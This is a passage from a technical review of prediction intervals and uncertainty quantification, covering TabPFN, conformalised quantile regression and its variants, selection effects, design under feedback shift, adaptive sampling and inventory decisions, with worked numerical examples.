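### Tasks unlike the simulated ones

The target distribution is correct on average over the simulator's tasks, but its accuracy for a real table depends on how closely the real task matches the simulated ones.

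Suppose the simulator draws each mean from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The ideal network then pulls its estimate towards 0, because means far from 0 are rare in training. If the true mean is 5 and the table has one observation, the network's estimate is 2.5 on average. Its 95% interval extends 2.40 on either side and covers only 46% of outcomes. With four observations, the estimate averages 4 and coverage rises to 85%. The intervals are exactly as wide as they would be for a true mean of 0, so users cannot tell from the width that coverage is below 95%.

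In that case more data would eventually solve the problem. But if every simulated task has a noise standard deviation of 1 and the real noise has a standard deviation of 2, coverage approaches 67% however many rows the user supplies. An ideal network treats the noise level as known because that level never varied in training. An actual network might do better or worse, since training does not determine its output on tasks that the simulator cannot produce.

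Hülskamp and colleagues divide the error of a PFN on real tasks into three parts. Context error comes from having a limited table, and even an exact Bayesian calculation would have it. Amortization error is the gap between the trained network and its target, which *TabCUQ* (2026) attributes to the limits of the network's design, finite training data and imperfect optimisation. Prior error comes from differences between real and simulated tasks, and Hülskamp and colleagues say that measuring it remains an open problem for PFNs.

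### Tests of TabPFN and related networks

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFN v2.5 on engineering formulas and standard test functions with added noise. They used tables with 10 or 40 rows per input feature. The results below are for two problems with ten features. Widths and errors are in standard deviations of the outcome, and the last column gives the typical error of the point predictions at the higher noise level.

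| Problem | Rows | Width, noise of 0.005 | Width, noise of 0.05 | Typical error, noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing weight | 100 | 0.164 | 0.294 | 0.070 |
| Aircraft wing weight | 400 | 0.082 | 0.224 | 0.057 |
| Rosenbrock function | 100 | 2.015 | 2.010 | 0.386 |
| Rosenbrock function | 400 | 0.467 | 0.517 | 0.122 |

A 95% interval that reflected only noise would be 0.020 wide at the lower noise level and 0.196 wide at the higher one, regardless of the number of rows. TabPFN's intervals were wider than this, and they narrowed with more rows. For the Rosenbrock function with 100 rows, increasing the noise tenfold barely changed the width, so nearly all of the width reflected uncertainty about the function.

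The widths were also about the right size. If errors are normal, a correct 95% interval is 3.92 times as wide as the typical error. At the higher noise level, the ratio was between 3.9 and 4.2 in three of the four cases and 5.2 for the Rosenbrock function with 100 data rows. This is good evidence that a single network's interval can reflect epistemic uncertainty, but it is only indirect evidence about the location test because it concerns the number of data rows rather than gaps between them.

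The epistemic uncertainty left after seeing a dataset depends on what the model assumes. Johnson and colleagues compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes, which start from an explicit assumption about how smooth the function is. On the Griewank function with ten features, 100 rows and little noise, the Gaussian process's intervals had an average width of 0.111 and almost no misses, while TabPFN's were about 20 times as wide, at 2.27. The smoothness assumption happened to suit that function. On a buckling problem with 40 rows and little noise, the Gaussian process was badly overconfident, with an average interval width of 0.044 and a typical error of 0.174. Its Winkler score of 1.57 was worse than TabPFN's 0.66.

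To test whether a trained PFN reaches its target, Hülskamp and colleagues trained one from scratch on tasks simple enough for a slow but accurate Bayesian method to solve. The network had to predict a class instead of a number. It came very close to the Bayesian method across a range of table sizes. Most of the remaining gap came from a small share of inputs, and the gap was larger for table sizes that were rare in training.

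They also found that independently trained PFNs do not fully agree. With one small model, two networks chose different classes for 9.1% of predictions on real datasets after training on about 10,000 simulated datasets, and further training reduced this only to 7.6%. Other error from limited training data kept shrinking, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of datasets. Averaging eight full-size networks improved on the average single network on all 38 classification and all 13 regression datasets in their main benchmark. Disagreement was higher on datasets that the simulator could not have produced, so an ensemble of PFNs may give some of the warning that a single PFN lacks. Like an ordinary ensemble, it cannot reveal an error that all its networks share.

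### Separating the two parts of a PFN's interval

A PFN's interval can include the right amount of epistemic uncertainty without showing how much of its width comes from it. The predicted distribution alone does not determine the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, a point made both in *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) and in the comparison of inputs A and B.

Simulated training data can get around this, which real data rarely can. The simulator computes f(x) before adding noise, so the designer knows both f(x) and the noise in every outcome and can train a network to output them separately, as *Decoupled PFNs* proposes. The split still depends on the simulator, so if real noise differs from simulated noise, the network may attribute the difference to the wrong part.

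*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) instead extracts an estimate of epistemic uncertainty from an existing TabPFN. The method shuffles the rows of the user's table, gives the network a growing portion of them, and records how much the prediction changes. A prediction that keeps shifting as rows are added would probably shift again with more data, which is what epistemic uncertainty means. In the paper's coverage experiments, the approximation was accurate with 1,000 rows. This is a limitation for smaller tables, where epistemic uncertainty is likely to be greatest.

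## What calibration on held-out data repairs

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to correct a trained network's intervals without changing the network. Errors on held-out data include both the error in f̂ and the noise, so the correction can bring average coverage to the target without estimating either one.

### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, applied this idea to models that output a lower and an upper quantile. The procedure has five steps:

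1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the network on the training set only.
3. Give each calibration case a score, max(lower bound − y, y − upper bound).
4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. Move both bounds of every new interval outwards by that score.

The score is the distance by which an outcome misses its interval or, for an outcome inside the interval, minus the distance to the nearer bound. If the interval runs from 10 to 20, an outcome of 23 scores 3 and an outcome of 12 scores −2. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the rank is 0.9 × 100, so the correction is the 90th lowest score. A correction of 1.5 widens every interval by 1.5 at each end. If the network's intervals were too wide, the correction is negative, and a value of −0.5 narrows every interval by 0.5 at each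 end. The same correction works for bounds trained with LUBE or QD.

Calibration guarantees that a new outcome falls inside its corrected interval with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any sample size, data distribution and network, however badly the network overfits. It requires only that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition.

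The new outcome lies inside the corrected interval exactly when its score is no higher than the 90th lowest of the 99. Ignoring ties, exchangeability means the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 90. More generally, if no scores tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

That probability averages over calibration sets as well as new cases, so the long-run coverage of the corrected intervals varies from one calibration set to another. The standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 independent calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000. Exchangeability also fails when new cases come from a different source, as with the shifted images described earlier, and it can fail for cases that a user selects because of their intervals.

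On 11 datasets with a 90% coverage target, Romano and colleagues found that quantile networks covered 88.5% of test outcomes on average without the correction and 90.05% with it. The corrected intervals were also about 6% narrower, even though the corrected networks had trained on half as many examples. Romano and colleagues suggest the intervals were narrower because the correction can shrink intervals that are too wide, and because they had tuned the corrected networks' quantile levels by cross-validation.

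### Where the extra width goes

The correction is the same at every input, so it cannot put extra width where data are thin. Suppose that intervals cover only half of the outcomes at a tenth of inputs. Overall coverage is still 90% if coverage elsewhere is 94.4%, because

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 0.90

Conformalised quantile regression can produce this result. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere and the network has learned it correctly, so every interval has a half-width of 1.64. At 90% of inputs f̂ is exact. At the other 10%, where data were scarce, the error in f̂ is normal with a standard deviation of 2.66. Before calibration, coverage is 90% at the familiar inputs, 44% at the unfamiliar ones and 85% overall. Calibration adds 0.27 to each end of every interval. This raises coverage to 94.4% at the familiar inputs, where it was already 90%, but only to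 50% at the unfamiliar ones, where reaching 90% would require adding about 3.0 to each end.

Separate half-widths of 1.64 and 4.67 for the two groups would give 90% coverage in each, with a mean width less than 2% greater than under the uniform correction.

Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, proved that conformalised quantile regression is asymptotically efficient under some additional assumptions, meaning that its intervals approach the ideal ones with enough data. But that result relies on the quantile estimates becoming accurate, and they are not accurate at unfamiliar inputs.

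### Why no method can promise coverage everywhere

A guarantee of 90% coverage at every input would solve the problem. But *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2023) notes that the impossibility result mentioned earlier rules out a useful guarantee of this kind without assumptions about the distribution. This is because a finite dataset cannot rule out strange behaviour close to any particular input.

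Suppose a method uses 1,000 examples in total for training and calibration. Around any input x, there is a neighbourhood that contains only one input in ten million. If every outcome in that neighbourhood changed to some value M, a dataset of 1,000 examples would still miss the neighbourhood 99.99% of the time, so the method would almost always receive the same data as before and return the same interval at x. The guarantee must hold after the change too, so the interval at x must contain M about 90% of the time. Since M could be any number, the interval must contain every number about 90% of the time, which makes its average width infinite.

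The argument fails for groups common enough to appear in the data. Someone who could identify the unfamiliar tenth of inputs in advance could calibrate that group separately. But only about 10 of the 99 calibration cases would belong to it, and a 90% target requires at least nine, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores.

For single inputs, a method has to assume something, such as that f changes slowly or that an ensemble's members disagree more where f̂ has larger error. Several methods use such an assumption to decide which inputs get wider intervals, and their marginal guarantee still holds if the assumption is wrong.

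### Scaling the correction by disagreement

One early method varied the correction by multiplying it by the distance between the estimated quantiles and the median. Sesia and Candès found that the uniform correction typically gave tighter intervals. Rossellini and colleagues think that such methods scale by the wrong quantity. The distance between quantiles measures noise, which the interval already allows for, whereas the correction is meant to make up for errors in the quantiles. They give the example of a demographic group that is rare in a medical study but has a narrow range of outcomes. Its intervals need a large correction, but scaling by noise gives them a small one.

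Their alternative, uncertainty-aware conformalised quantile regression, has two versions. The scaling version trains many quantile models, for instance on bootstrap samples, and measures the standard deviation g(x) of their estimates of each bound. The interval is

[lower − t × g_lower(x), upper + t × g_upper(x)]

and calibration chooses the multiplier t. The percentile version sorts the estimates of each bound and lets calibration choose a rank. With 100 models and a rank of 80, the upper bound is the 80th lowest of the upper estimates and the lower bound is the 21st lowest of the lower estimates. The interval is therefore wider where the models disagree more.

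In the worked example, a perfect g would be 2.66 at the unfamiliar inputs and zero elsewhere. Calibration would then set t to 1.14 and produce the correct intervals. Doubling g everywhere would halve t and change nothing, so calibration corrects the overall scale of the ignorance estimate. It doesn't correct the pattern. If the models share most of their error at the unfamiliar inputs, their disagreement there might be only two or ten times what it is elsewhere:

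| Correction | Half-width, familiar | Coverage, familiar | Half-width, unfamiliar | Coverage, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 90% | 1.64 | 44% |
| Uniform | 1.91 | 94% | 1.91 | 50% |
| Disagreement twice as large at unfamiliar inputs | 1.88 | 94% | 2.11 | 54% |
| Disagreement ten times as large | 1.77 | 92% | 2.89 | 69% |
| Perfect estimate | 1.64 | 90% | 4.67 | 90% |

The disagreement rows use assumed values of 0.3 and 0.1 for the models' disagreement at familiar inputs, but only the ratio matters. Every row except the first has 90% marginal coverage, so a user who checked only that could not tell a perfect ignorance estimate from a nearly useless one.

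Rossellini and colleagues tested both new versions on 100 simulated points from a curve that oscillates faster as x approaches 0, where data were also scarce. With the uniform correction, coverage was too low near zero and too high elsewhere, while both new versions stayed close to 90% across the range. The researchers had chosen training settings that encouraged overfitting, because a network that learned the quantiles well would need little correction.

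Rossellini and colleagues used neural networks to compare the methods on nine real datasets. The scaling version had a better Winkler score than the uniform correction on seven of them, but the average improvement was only 0.3%. They point out that quantile models often cover close to 90% before calibration, which leaves a small correction to distribute. The percentile version improved the score by 3.6% on average and by 10% on house prices. Some of that gain may come from better bounds, because this version replaces the original bounds with ranked estimates. It can also run out of estimates, and in a comparison in *CLEAR* it returned infinitely wide intervals in one of ten runs on an energy-efficiency dataset.

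Rossellini and colleagues acknowledge that their methods depend on a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They estimate it from the variance of the models, so they recommend the methods for models with high variance and low bias.

### Predicting the size of the miss

Calibration scores contain information about where intervals miss by the most. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) introduced EPICSCORE, which uses this information by splitting the calibration data into two parts. It fits a Bayesian model to the first part to predict the distribution of scores at each input. The prediction averages over all versions of the model that are plausible given the data, so it should spread out where calibration cases are few. EPICSCORE uses the second part to choose one percentile level for all inputs, such as the 92nd, then widens each interval by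 that percentile of the score distribution predicted for its input. In the worked example, a perfect score model would add nothing to the intervals for familiar inputs and 3.0 to each end of those for unfamiliar ones.

Cabezas and colleagues tested three versions on 13 datasets, using decision trees for the original quantiles. The best version predicted the scores with a neural network and dropout. Compared with conformalised quantile regression, it improved the Winkler score by 24% on wave-energy data, 14% on house prices and 13% on power-plant output. It did not improve the Winkler score on student achievement or medical spending.

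These gains may have little to do with the Bayesian averaging. Scores on held-out data already include the error in f̂, so a model without the averaging could also learn where the original intervals are too narrow, if enough calibration cases lie there. None of the other methods compared predicted the scores without the averaging, so the results do not show how much it contributed.

### Separate weights for noise and ignorance

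*CLEAR* lets held-out data set two numbers instead of one:

half-width = γ₁ × noise estimate + γ₂ × ignorance estimate

The noise estimate comes from quantile regression on the errors of a point prediction, and the ignorance estimate comes from the spread of 100 bootstrap models. The two estimates are weighted by γ₁ and γ₂. For each candidate ratio γ₂/γ₁, calibration finds the γ₁ that gives enough coverage, and the method keeps the ratio with the lowest pinball loss. Like the QD ensemble, it adds half-widths instead of variances, and the weights can compensate for this only on average. The main experiments used the same held-out data to choose the ratio and to calibrate, so the exact coverage guarantee applies only to a modified version of the method.

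On 17 datasets with a 95% target, after all intervals were rescaled to the same test coverage, those from ordinary quantile regression were 28.3% wider than CLEAR's, and those from the bootstrap ensemble were 17.5% wider. When quantile regression was applied to the errors instead of the outcomes, its intervals were only 3% wider, so most of the 28.3% came from a better noise model. This version's pinball loss was still 9.4% higher than CLEAR's, which suggests that the ignorance term mainly moved width to where it was needed. As in the worked example, this hardly changes the average width.

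The two weights might also reveal which kind of uncertainty dominates. In a test on house prices in Ames, Iowa, the paper reports the ratio of the weighted ignorance part to the weighted noise part:

| Training data | Ignorance part divided by noise part |
|---|---|
| 2 features | 0.03 |
| All features | 7.7 |
| All features, half the examples | 14.1 |
| All features, a fifth of the examples | 250.5 |

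The direction is right, since removing features turns explained variation into noise and removing examples increases ignorance. The sizes are hard to believe. A ratio of 250 would mean that noise accounts for 0.4% of the interval's width. The weight ratio behind that figure was 100, the highest value in the search, so the optimum may lie beyond the range searched. The noise model also learned from errors on the training data, which overfitting makes too small, so the ignorance term may have received a large weight partly to make up for the missing noise.

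### An envelope of plausible distributions

*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) builds an allowance for epistemic uncertainty into the interval before calibrating it. Its network uses dropout to produce 1,000 versions of the lower and upper quantiles at each input, each representing a plausible distribution of outcomes. The method discards the most extreme lower and upper bounds, and the outermost remaining bounds form an envelope. Conformal calibration then moves both ends of every envelope by the same amount τ.

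A setting γ controls how much the method discards. With γ = 0.1, the envelope's upper end is the 95th percentile of the upper bounds, and with γ = 0.75 it is the 62.5th. An adaptive version lowers γ for inputs far from their nearest training examples, but the default settings make this adjustment small. The upper end is the 79th percentile for an input at the median distance and the 86th for one more distant than 95% of the training inputs. Most of the widening where data are scarce therefore has to come from disagreement among the dropout versions, but in the simulation by Sluijterman and colleagues described earlier, dropout's confidence intervals narrowed there.

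On 12 datasets, CREDO nevertheless did better than conformalised quantile regression at isolated inputs. Cabezas and colleagues labelled the most isolated 5% of test cases as outliers and compared their interval widths with those of the 20% most central cases. The target was 90%, and the results for six of the datasets, using a fixed γ, were:

| Dataset | Width ratio, uniform correction | Width ratio, CREDO | Outlier coverage, uniform correction | Outlier coverage, CREDO |
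|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.83 | 1.09 | 87% | 92% |
| Student achievement | 0.90 | 0.99 | 79% | 88% |
| Red wine | 0.88 | 1.24 | 82% | 91% |
| Power grid | 1.00 | 0.96 | 91% | 88% |
| House prices | 1.36 | 1.64 | 89% | 92% |
| Wave energy | 1.16 | 1.25 | 85% | 86% |

On half of the 12 datasets, the uniform correction left outliers with narrower intervals than central cases. Across all 12, outlier coverage averaged 86% with the uniform correction and 90% with CREDO. The adaptive γ barely changed the width ratios.

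The comparison is seriously confounded because CREDO used a neural network, while the rival methods used gradient-boosted trees, which have the extrapolation problem mentioned earlier. Some of the difference at outliers may therefore come from the choice of model. Testing the uniform correction on the same network would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the correction method. The outliers also came from random splits of each dataset, so they test CREDO on rare cases but not on data from a new source.

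CREDO also divides each interval's width into three parts. The average width of the 1,000 versions' own intervals counts as noise, whatever the envelope adds counts as ignorance, and 2τ is the calibration correction. For example, if the versions' intervals have an average width of 3.3, the envelope is 4.5 wide and τ is 0.2, then the final width of 4.9 consists of 3.3 for noise, 1.2 for ignorance and 0.4 for calibration. Cabezas and colleagues found that the ignorance share tended to be higher for outliers than for central cases, and the difference was pronounced on six of the 12 datasets.

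The shares are more useful for comparing inputs than for measuring ignorance, because the ignorance part depends on γ. If the versions' bounds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the envelope adds 1.64 to the width with γ = 0.1 and 0.32 with γ = 0.75. The width attributed to ignorance is about five times as large with the first setting, even though the network and data are the same. Marginal coverage cannot show which amount is right, because calibration adjusts τ to reach 90% either way.

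## Using prediction intervals to make decisions

Calibration gives intervals the right coverage on average across all cases, but people usually act on cases they have selected. A drug company, for example, tests its most promising compounds rather than a random sample. Selecting cases this way can make the coverage wrong, and the size of the error depends on how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

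### Picking the best of 20

Suppose 20 options each have a true mean outcome of 0. A model estimates each mean with an independent normal error that has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in a new outcome also has a standard deviation of 1. A developer picks the option with the highest estimate and then observes its outcome.

Before the pick, coverage is the same as for the earlier forecaster with one observation: 83.4% for the noise-only interval, ±1.96, and 95% for the full interval, ±2.77. But the picked option is not typical. The highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87, so its estimate is almost always too high. If M is that highest error and h is the interval's half-width, coverage of the pick is the average over M of

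Φ(M + h) − Φ(M − h)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Numerical integration gives 53.6% for the noise-only interval and 79.0% for the full one. Nearly all the misses are disappointments, with outcomes below the lower bound.

The damage grows with the estimation error and with the number of options:

| Options | Estimation error | Noise-only, all options | Noise-only, picks | Full, all options | Full, picks |
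|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 92% | 84% | 95% | 89% |
| 20 | 1 | 83% | 54% | 95% | 79% |
| 100 | 1 | 83% | 31% | 95% | 60% |

The first row corresponds to four observations of each option. The loss of coverage is due only to epistemic uncertainty. The noise in a future outcome is independent of the developer's choice, so without estimation error, coverage would stay at 95% however the developer chose.

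The full interval fails because it allows equally for overestimates and underestimates, while the option picked is more likely to have been overestimated. Moving the interval works better than widening it. Someone who knew that the options were equally good would ignore the differences between the estimates and centre the interval on their average, where ±2.01 covers 95% of picks.

The problem is smaller when the options' true means differ, as they do in practice. If the true means also have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 1.32 on average, and the full interval covers about 87% of picks. A Bayesian forecaster who knew how the true means varied would halve every estimate and use ±2.40, which covers 95% of picks under any selection rule based on the estimates. This correction requires knowing how much the true means vary, which is hard.

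The options might also be 20 treatments for one patient, where the doctor sees only the outcome of the chosen treatment. Zheng and Jin (2026) point out in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* that 95% coverage for each action separately does not ensure 95% coverage for the action someone takes. A cautious doctor might choose the treatment whose interval has the highest lower bound. When all the intervals are equally wide, that is the treatment with the highest estimate, so coverage is again 79%. Intervals wide enough for all 20 to hold at once would solve the problem, but their half-width would have to be about 4.3.

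Zheng and Jin instead calibrate the intervals for the outcome of the action that the user chooses based on those intervals. They report that this gave valid coverage and better decisions than existing methods in simulations and in a real email-marketing experiment.

### Coverage for the cases that get picked

The same problem arises when a user ranks many cases and follows up on only a few. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that coverage among cases chosen for their high predictions may fall far below the nominal rate. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data in which more than 30% of the seemingly promising prediction sets missed the actual outcome, although the intended miss rate was 1%.

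Jin and Ren developed a conformal method that guarantees coverage for the selected cases. For each selected case, it works as follows:

1. Swap the case with one of the calibration cases and apply the selection rule again.
2. If the rule now selects the calibration case, add that case to a reference set.
3. Repeat this for every calibration case.
4. Calibrate the interval with the scores of the reference set only.

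The selected case and its reference cases all passed the same selection, so every ordering of their scores is again equally likely, and the usual ranking argument applies. If a user picks the test cases with the highest predictions, the reference set is the calibration cases whose predictions are higher than those of every unpicked test case.

The method needs a lot of data. When a user picks one case out of 20, an average of about 9.5% of the calibration cases qualify as reference cases. A 95% interval requires at least 19 reference cases, so about 200 calibration cases would supply just enough on average.

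Jin and Ren tested the method on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV. The coverage of ordinary conformal sets was too high at one end of the ranking and too low at the other. Which end was too low depended on the score they used for calibration, so a user could not assume that selection always lowers coverage. In a regression task, predicting how strongly a drug binds to its target, ordinary intervals missed the true value too often for the most promising drug-target pairs. The new method came close to the intended coverage in both tasks.

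Users can also select cases by the width of their prediction intervals. A hospital, for example, might ask doctors to review only the patients with wide intervals and trust the narrow ones. Some of those will be narrow only because the network has underestimated its uncertainty, so exempting these patients from review is risky unless the hospital has checked the coverage of the narrow intervals separately.

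### When choices determine the next data

Jin and Ren's guarantee assumes that the test cases resembled the calibration cases before anyone selected them, which is not true of designed cases. For example, a protein engineer may train a model on measured sequences and then use it to propose new ones with higher predicted fitness (a useful property such as brightness). In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this feedback covariate shift, in which the training data determine which inputs come next but the relation between input and outcome stays the same.

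Their remedy weights each case by how much more common its input is among designs than in the training data:

weight(x) = density of x among designs / density of x in the training data

The engineer then gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the designs. This is enough if the engineer has kept the calibration data out of training. Otherwise the method takes much more computation, because each training example helped shape the model that produced the designs. For each example, the engineer has to work out which designs the model would have been likely to produce without it.

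The weights also make intervals wider for unusual designs. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases with a weight of 1 each and the target is 90%. A design with a weight above 11 has more than a tenth of the total weight, so its interval is infinite. The two densities alone determine this allowance for ignorance.

Fannjiang and colleagues first tested the method on 8,192 fluorescent protein variants, all measured in the laboratory, so every design had a known outcome. They trained simple regression models on 96 to 384 proteins and varied how strongly they favoured high predictions when choosing designs. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target, reaching 92.4% at most. When they used few training examples and favoured high predictions most strongly, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the data.

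The second test used measurements of about 8.6 million variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy. A neural network predicted how well each variant would package its genetic cargo, and a setting from 1 to 7 controlled how strongly the designs followed those predictions. Coverage was very close to 90% at every setting, but at 7, more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a setting of 4 or 5, because up to 4 the designs' predicted packaging improved while the intervals hardly widened.

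Point predictions alone would not have led to that choice, because they kept improving as the setting rose. The danger of relying on them alone is clearer with the fluorescent proteins, where raising the setting past a moderate level kept increasing the predicted red brightness but lowered the share of designs whose whole interval lay above the brightness of a parent protein.

The method requires both densities. Protein engineers often know them because they chose how to generate the training sequences and the designs. A lender whose past decisions influence who applies next would have to estimate them, and the coverage guarantee would then depend on those estimates.

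### Choosing what to try next

Designers sometimes choose an input to learn about it. A common rule is to try the input with the highest upper bound, which should turn out to be either good or informative. This works if the bound reflects epistemic uncertainty, but it can fail badly with prediction intervals.

Suppose a developer already knows the means of two options. The first has a mean of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the second has a mean of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The upper ends of their 95% prediction intervals are 9.8 and 2.96, so a rule that picks the option with the higher upper end will always pick the first, at an average loss of 1 per trial. More data won't change this, because the width of the intervals comes entirely from noise.

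Noise still matters for planning experiments, because a noisy trial teaches less than a quiet one. Suppose that both means are unknown, the developer knows the noise levels, and the aim is to estimate both means as accurately as possible with 100 trials. After one trial of each option, three rules would divide the trials as follows:

| Rule for the next trial | Trials of the noisy option | Trials of the quiet option | Sum of the two error variances |
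|---|---|---|---|
| Widest prediction interval | 99 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Most uncertain mean | 96 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Largest reduction in total error | 83 | 17 | 0.36 |

The best rule needs both the noise level and the uncertainty about the mean. A prediction interval combines them into one width.

Heiss and colleagues consider good estimates of epistemic uncertainty essential for Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input by repeatedly choosing where to evaluate an unknown function. They describe Khosravi and colleagues' two-bound network as accounting only for noise in the data. In their high-dimensional searches, their own method, NOMU, did as well as or better than every method they compared it with. Those searches had no noise, so all the uncertainty was epistemic, and they did not test whether NOMU avoids evaluating inputs that are uncertain only because of noise.

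### Adaptive sampling with interval networks

In *Adaptive Sampling to Reduce Epistemic Uncertainty Using Prediction Interval-Generation Neural Networks*, Morales and Sheppard (2025) tried to use the intervals from their DualAQD networks to guide experiments. They start the networks with wide intervals, as PI3NN does, but acknowledge that the width "cannot be split effectively into its epistemic and aleatoric components without further information". They get this information from nearby training outcomes.

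To assess a location, they take all training points within a set distance of it whose outcomes fall inside their own intervals. They then compute

Q = smallest gap between an outcome and its upper bound + smallest gap between an outcome and its lower bound

Suppose the intervals near a location all run from 0 to 10. If the only nearby outcome is 4, it is 4 from the lower bound and 6 from the upper, so Q is 10, the full width. If the nearby outcomes are 1, 4 and 9, the smallest gap is 1 on each side and Q is 2. Outcomes close to both bounds suggest that noise accounts for the interval's width and that more data would not narrow it much. If there are no training points nearby, Q is the width of the interval.

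Q can track epistemic uncertainty even when the network's interval contains none, because Q shrinks as the number of nearby outcomes grows. Suppose that the noise is normal with standard deviation s and the network has learned the exact noise interval, with no allowance for ignorance. With 1, 4 and 10 nearby outcomes inside the interval, Q averages 3.9s, 2.1s and 1.3s. Each figure is about four times s/√n, the standard error of an average of n outcomes. Where there are no nearby outcomes, Q can track epistemic uncertainty only if the network's interval widens.

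The next step is to choose the location where a new observation should reduce the total of Q the most. Morales and Sheppard assume that an observation removes all of Q at its own location and a share ρ² of it at a distance d, where

ρ = exp(−d² / 2r²)

and r is a length the user sets. At a distance of r, an observation removes 37%. They acknowledge that Q may not be purely epistemic, in which case an observation would remove less than this.

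Morales and Sheppard compared the method with three others on three synthetic curves and a simulated wheat field. In each of 50 rounds, every method chose where to observe next. To score the choices, they trained a new interval network on the resulting data and measured how far its bounds were from the ideal noise-only bounds. The table gives the area under the curve of this error over the 50 rounds, averaged over ten runs, so lower values are better.

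| Problem | Dropout | Gaussian process | Ensemble of normalising flows | Morales and Sheppard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine curve | 112.6 | 123.9 | 113.4 | 97.3 |
| Sine curve | 113.8 | 110.2 | 106.4 | 86.0 |
| Curve with changing frequency | 30.4 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| Simulated wheat field | 614.7 | 593.5 | 730.8 | 496.9 |

Their method had the lowest error on every problem, 14% to 26% below that of the best alternative. All 12 pairwise differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, though only five would remain so after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. The scoring may also have favoured the method, because the same type of network was used to select the data and to evaluate them. A more serious problem is that no competing method simply sampled where the interval was widest, so the results do not show how much the neighbourhood measure improves on the interval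 alone.

In the wheat problem, the most profitable amount of nitrogen fertiliser depends on the whole curve relating nitrogen to yield, so a farmer needs to know more than where the yield peaks. Morales and Sheppard based their simulated curve on a real field, with six permitted fertiliser rates and random rainfall. They used a simulation because a real site can receive only one rate per season, so different methods cannot be compared on it. Each round represented one growing season, so repeating the experiment on a single site would take at least 50 years.

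The paper also gives two formulas for the noise in this problem, one with ten times the variance of the other. The difference matters because nitrogen changes the simulated yield by at most about 1.5 units. With the higher-variance formula, the noise is about as big as the effect the farmer wants to measure.

### How much to order

Some decisions do not require separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a shop must order stock before it knows demand, and each unit of shortage costs 9 while each unit of surplus costs 1. The shop's cost is ten times the pinball loss with τ = 9/(9 + 1), so the best order is the 90th percentile of demand.

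A central 95% interval gives the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles instead. If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the interval runs from 60.8 to 139.2:

| Order | Units | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the interval | 100 | 79.8 |
| 90th percentile | 125.6 | 35.1 |
| Upper end of the interval | 139.2 | 41.1 |

A shop that knew demand was normally distributed could calculate the 90th percentile from the interval. Without that knowledge, the 90th percentile could be almost anywhere between the two bounds. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a prediction set does not indicate which of its members are more credible, so users have to find their own way of choosing among them. With calibrated probabilities, users can directly weigh one error against another.

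A developer who knows the costs in advance can avoid the problem by training a network with the pinball loss at τ = 0.9. This estimates the 0.9 quantile, which is also the upper end of a central 80% interval. LUBE and QD are less suitable here because they control total coverage but not the share of misses that fall above the upper bound.

The order depends only on the total uncertainty. Suppose the standard deviation of 20 combines noise of 16 with an estimation error of 12. If the network captured only the noise, the shop would order 120.5 units at an expected cost of 36.4, just 4% above the minimum.

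The split matters much more if the shop can pay for a market survey first. A survey that revealed the true mean would leave only the noise and reduce the expected cost from 35.1 to 28.1, so it would be worth up to 7.0. If all the uncertainty were noise, the interval could be the same, but the survey would be worth nothing. The interval is therefore enough to choose how much to order once the costs and the shape of demand are known, but not to decide whether to pay for a survey first.

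### When the aim is to avoid bad outcomes

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, make a stronger case for intervals. They agree that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average result. But some people want a guarantee that the result will be at least some value v with, say, 95% probability, and they prefer the action with the highest v. In finance, v is called the value at risk.

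Kiyani and colleagues prove two results for risk-averse users. If a user knows only a prediction set with 95% marginal coverage, the best policy against the worst possible distribution is to choose the action with the best worst-case outcome inside the set. If the sets are designed for the decision, this policy does as well for these users as one based on the full distribution of the data.

Under the policy, the shop orders the amount that makes the worst surplus cost equal to the worst shortage cost. For an interval from l to u, that amount is l + 0.9(u − l), and the largest possible cost when demand falls inside the interval is 0.9 times the interval's width. For the interval from 60.8 to 139.2, the shop orders 131.4 units and can expect a cost of at most 70.6 with 95% probability.

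If the worst cost is proportional to the width, the best intervals for this shop are those with the smallest mean width at 95% overall coverage. LUBE has the same target, so the theorem gives a reason to use LUBE's criterion even though it fails as a measure of noise.

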